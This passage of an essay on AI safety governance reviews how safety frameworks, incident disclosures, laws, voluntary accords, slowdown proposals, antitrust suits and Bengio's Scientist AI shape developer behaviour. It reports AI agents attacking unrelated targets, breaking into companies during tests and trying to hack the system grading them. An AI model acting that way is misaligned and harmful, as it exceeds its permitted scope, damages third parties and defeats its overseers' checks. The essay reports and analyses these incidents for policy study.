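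The same invention can be a different kind of safety measure depending on how it is used. A company that builds a guardrail and keeps it secret makes only its own agents safe. If it publishes the design, it makes safety cheaper for everyone. If outside researchers then use the guardrail to show that several companies' agents are dangerous, everyone learns of the danger, and a government could use the results to justify a fine. Both Scientist AI and a new alignment method could be useful in all of these ways. But if LawZero built a predictor that only its own customers used, a rival selling agents would have no selfish reason to change anything.

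## What has so far led other developers to act more safely

Real developers aren't always as selfish as the rival in the two-developer game, and since 2023 several have become more careful after a competitor or a government acted first. We often can't tell whether that action caused the change, because a company may have been planning it anyway. The best evidence usually comes from comparing what rivals did before and after the action.

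### Copying

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. METR compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they overlap a lot, for example in the dangerous capabilities they cover.

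Governments had a large part in this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks, and nine of the twelve companies with frameworks published their first one only after that. Anthropic's example alone can therefore explain at most two of the other eleven frameworks, though it also gave governments a format they could ask other developers to use. California went further with SB 53, a law that has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

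Sceptics can reply that the promises weakened as more developers adopted the documents. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and the three earliest adopters all now let careless rivals affect their own precautions.

At least one safety technique has spread without any law requiring it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements, and Bengio describes training on human approval as a standard stage in building today's leading models. The method spread because it made chatbots more useful, as we would expect in the game when a method doesn't put the developers who adopt it at a disadvantage.

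Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks responsible practices also spread through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

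This is plausible, since few people can do the work and even a selfish company wants to hire them. But Amodei gives no example of a practice that spread this way, and he has a stake in the theory because it is part of his case for founding Anthropic. He also admits that Anthropic influences its rivals most when it is ahead of them, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Other developers could adopt a guardrail based on Scientist AI, as they did training on human ratings, if it stopped agents from making expensive mistakes, such as deleting a customer's files, without blocking much useful work. Bengio's open letter might also influence developers through hiring, if researchers who left for LawZero told their old employers why. Companies will be much less likely to copy Scientist AI as a replacement for agents, because they would have to give up their main product.

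### What other companies' accidents changed

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is a good test of whether evidence from one company changes what another does. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.

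Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Anthropic's behaviour changed. In February it refused to promise a pause that its rivals might not join. In September it promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. The evaluators had started work by November.

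More safety measures followed on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

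Anthropic might have done some of this without OpenAI's incident. It had found break-ins by its own models, and according to Constantin no safety or security incident caused the November delay. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar accidents at Meta and Google. When four competitors have such accidents within a few months, it is hard to tell whether a company learned from the others or from its own. Amodei's explicit reference to OpenAI is unusually direct evidence that Anthropic learned from a competitor, although a chief executive may have a motive to draw attention to a competitor's accident.

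A sceptic would say that the incidents changed the companies' schedules by a few weeks but didn't change their plans. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models a day before Anthropic announced its delay. Google had already had its own accident and was still benefiting from the process that worried Amodei.

Scientist AI could make evidence of this kind more useful. Researchers could give a guardrail the recorded actions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and see whether it would have blocked them, then run it on ordinary tasks to count the false alarms. For a fair test, they would have to keep the incident out of the guardrail's training data. If the guardrail did well, every company with similar agents would learn that a remedy exists, but the result would not make companies disclose their accidents.

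### Laws and voluntary promises

Government orders changed rivals' behaviour most quickly, and neither company below had to be persuaded that the change was in its interest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers.

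But these orders only limited who could use the models. They don't affect internal tests like the one in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked Hugging Face.

Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If that company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, a ban would cost it much more, at €10 billion in revenue a year.

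It is too early to say whether these powers have led any developer to act more safely. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) described the Commission's questions about how the two companies contain and test their models. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, which would mean the law doesn't apply to some of the year's most serious accidents.

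The investigations could also discourage honesty, because both companies had disclosed the accidents themselves. Suppose disclosure costs a company $D$, while concealment costs it $C$ if the regulator finds out, which happens with probability $q$. A selfish company discloses only if

$$D < qC.$$

If regulators discover one hidden accident in four, getting caught hiding an accident has to hurt a developer more than four times as much as disclosing it. Regulators who want to hear about accidents should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than the accidents themselves.

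The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

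The Accord was given deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That criticism is fair, since a company can break the agreement without breaking the law. But the Accord got six companies to accept the same deadlines, which Anthropic's example had not led them to do. If all six have auditors by January, outside checking will have spread much faster than safety frameworks did, though an auditor may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

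| Measure | Binding? | Effect on developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes | Anthropic suspended two models, and OpenAI delayed and restricted one |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The largest developers must publish frameworks, which most had already done |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Questions to two companies, with formal investigations planned |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December |

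With a working Scientist AI, auditors and regulators could use the same Predictor to assess the actions of every company's agents and apply one threshold for unacceptable risk, instead of relying on each company's own monitor. This wouldn't settle whether the research exemption covers internal tests, or make a government willing to ban a popular product.

### Slowing down together

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a later total of 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

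The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as unable to slow down alone without losing out to the others. Signing a letter doesn't change that, since signing is easy and commits a company to nothing. Signing is more useful if each company would rather be careful as long as the others are, because it then gives each some reason to expect the others to be careful.

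Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Days earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying he believed no company understood alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

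In the November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes, citing Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has imposed only 14 on itself. The proposed common rule is four to six times as strict, which gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can sustain alone.

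Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up almost half its lead. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, though one morning of trading is weak evidence of how much restraint hurts a company.

Rivals have so far expressed support more than they have acted on it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so it is too soon to conclude that nobody will match it. But the other companies have had since September to turn their support into similar commitments.

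### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", thinks the companies are asking for too much. He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had already argued in September that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. A company that says it will slow down only if the government restricts everyone may be more interested in the restrictions than in slowing down.

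Others share this suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and exemptions from antitrust law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much friendlier to regulation than Sacks but opposes industry self-regulation. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic as the leader.

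A leaked draft of Anthropic's preferred law gives the critics some support. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a rule would seldom stop Anthropic or a small competitor, so the draft is better evidence that Anthropic wants lenient rules than that it wants to keep competitors out.

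Sacks is right that companies can slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses in training required nobody's permission. But a company can't by itself stop its rivals from using the time to overtake it, and this limits how long it will hold back.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability to make companies careful, and that the EU has chosen this approach too, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December. Liability is attractive because it makes a developer pay for harm to others. But it works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could cover only a quarter of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

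### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law makes a joint slowdown harder than separate ones. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

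Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter as a sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but their lawyer thinks private agreements between profit-seeking companies are dangerous because the companies would set safety rules to suit themselves. That worry is reasonable even if you want AI to slow down, because companies that agree on a pace in private can also agree on one that is too fast.

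To win, the subscribers will have to show that the executives made an agreement and didn't just publicly express the same opinion. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broader exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown.

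In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing antitrust law already lets competitors cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, companies can already share research and test methods, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for not doing so.

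A good safety method would avoid much of this difficulty. If LawZero published an effective guardrail, each company could install it without an agreement with the others. But Scientist AI would do little to support an agreement about speed. Anthropic couldn't use a guardrail that checks an agent's actions to find out whether Google had secretly begun a larger training run, though embedded evaluators might be able to find out.

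### What the United States and China have agreed

A slowdown confined to American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. After a September summit, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control.

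US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Nothing announced so far limits what a developer in either country may build or how fast.

The incident channel may be the most useful part. Amodei was moved by a detailed account of an accident at a competitor, and a Chinese developer might be too. But the channel will include only what each government chooses to report, and each may suspect that the other wants a slowdown to catch up or stay ahead. Amodei's proposals do little to reduce that suspicion. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to chips, and he says that authoritarian states must not build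 powerful AI first, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what China would get in return.

Scientist AI could help the two governments discuss a particular danger if both trusted its estimates. They would first have to agree on its training data, since neither would trust a predictor the other had trained in secret. Scientist AI would be little help in checking whether a country was hiding chips or data centres.

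### Bengio's coalition of countries

Bengio doesn't expect governments to pass sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies are asking for it. In his open letter, he recalls that Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council that were very similar to his own, but he thinks they haven't done enough to act on what they say.

Bengio therefore favours a plan that could start without the United States or China, in which a coalition of countries would jointly fund the development of safe AI and share its benefits. LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany looks like a modest beginning, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

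Sharing the benefits only among members would give countries a selfish reason to contribute. Suppose a full-scale system costs $6 billion, twelve countries split the bill equally, and each would gain $1 billion from using it. Each member pays $500 million and comes out $500 million ahead. If non-members could use the system for free, each member would be better off leaving and letting the others pay. If only members could use it, a country that left would save $500 million but give up the $1 billion gain.

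This conflicts with safety. The coalition would reduce the danger from other developers most by giving them its safety methods, but members have paid to get something outsiders don't. It could publish the methods and reserve the finished products and computing power for members. Competitors might then use the methods to make their own products more attractive, but that would be a success for safety.

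The coalition leaves the leading American and Chinese companies free to carry on, which is the obvious reason to doubt it. Its members have few frontier agents to give up, so their restraint directly removes little danger. They are also trying to catch up with companies that already have the staff, chips and customers. If they succeeded with an agentic version of Scientist AI, they would add another competitor to the race.

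Scientist AI matters more to the coalition than to any of the other efforts, because the coalition needs something to build. A predictor might be enough for public laboratories and hospitals, and an agentic version could compete for business customers. Neither would affect a company whose customers were already satisfied with ordinary agents, unless coalition members also restricted access to their markets. The EU can now restrict market access for models that break its rules. A coalition that included the whole EU could offer its members a safe system and keep dangerous ones out, but so far Germany is the only EU government contributing to LawZero's September funding.
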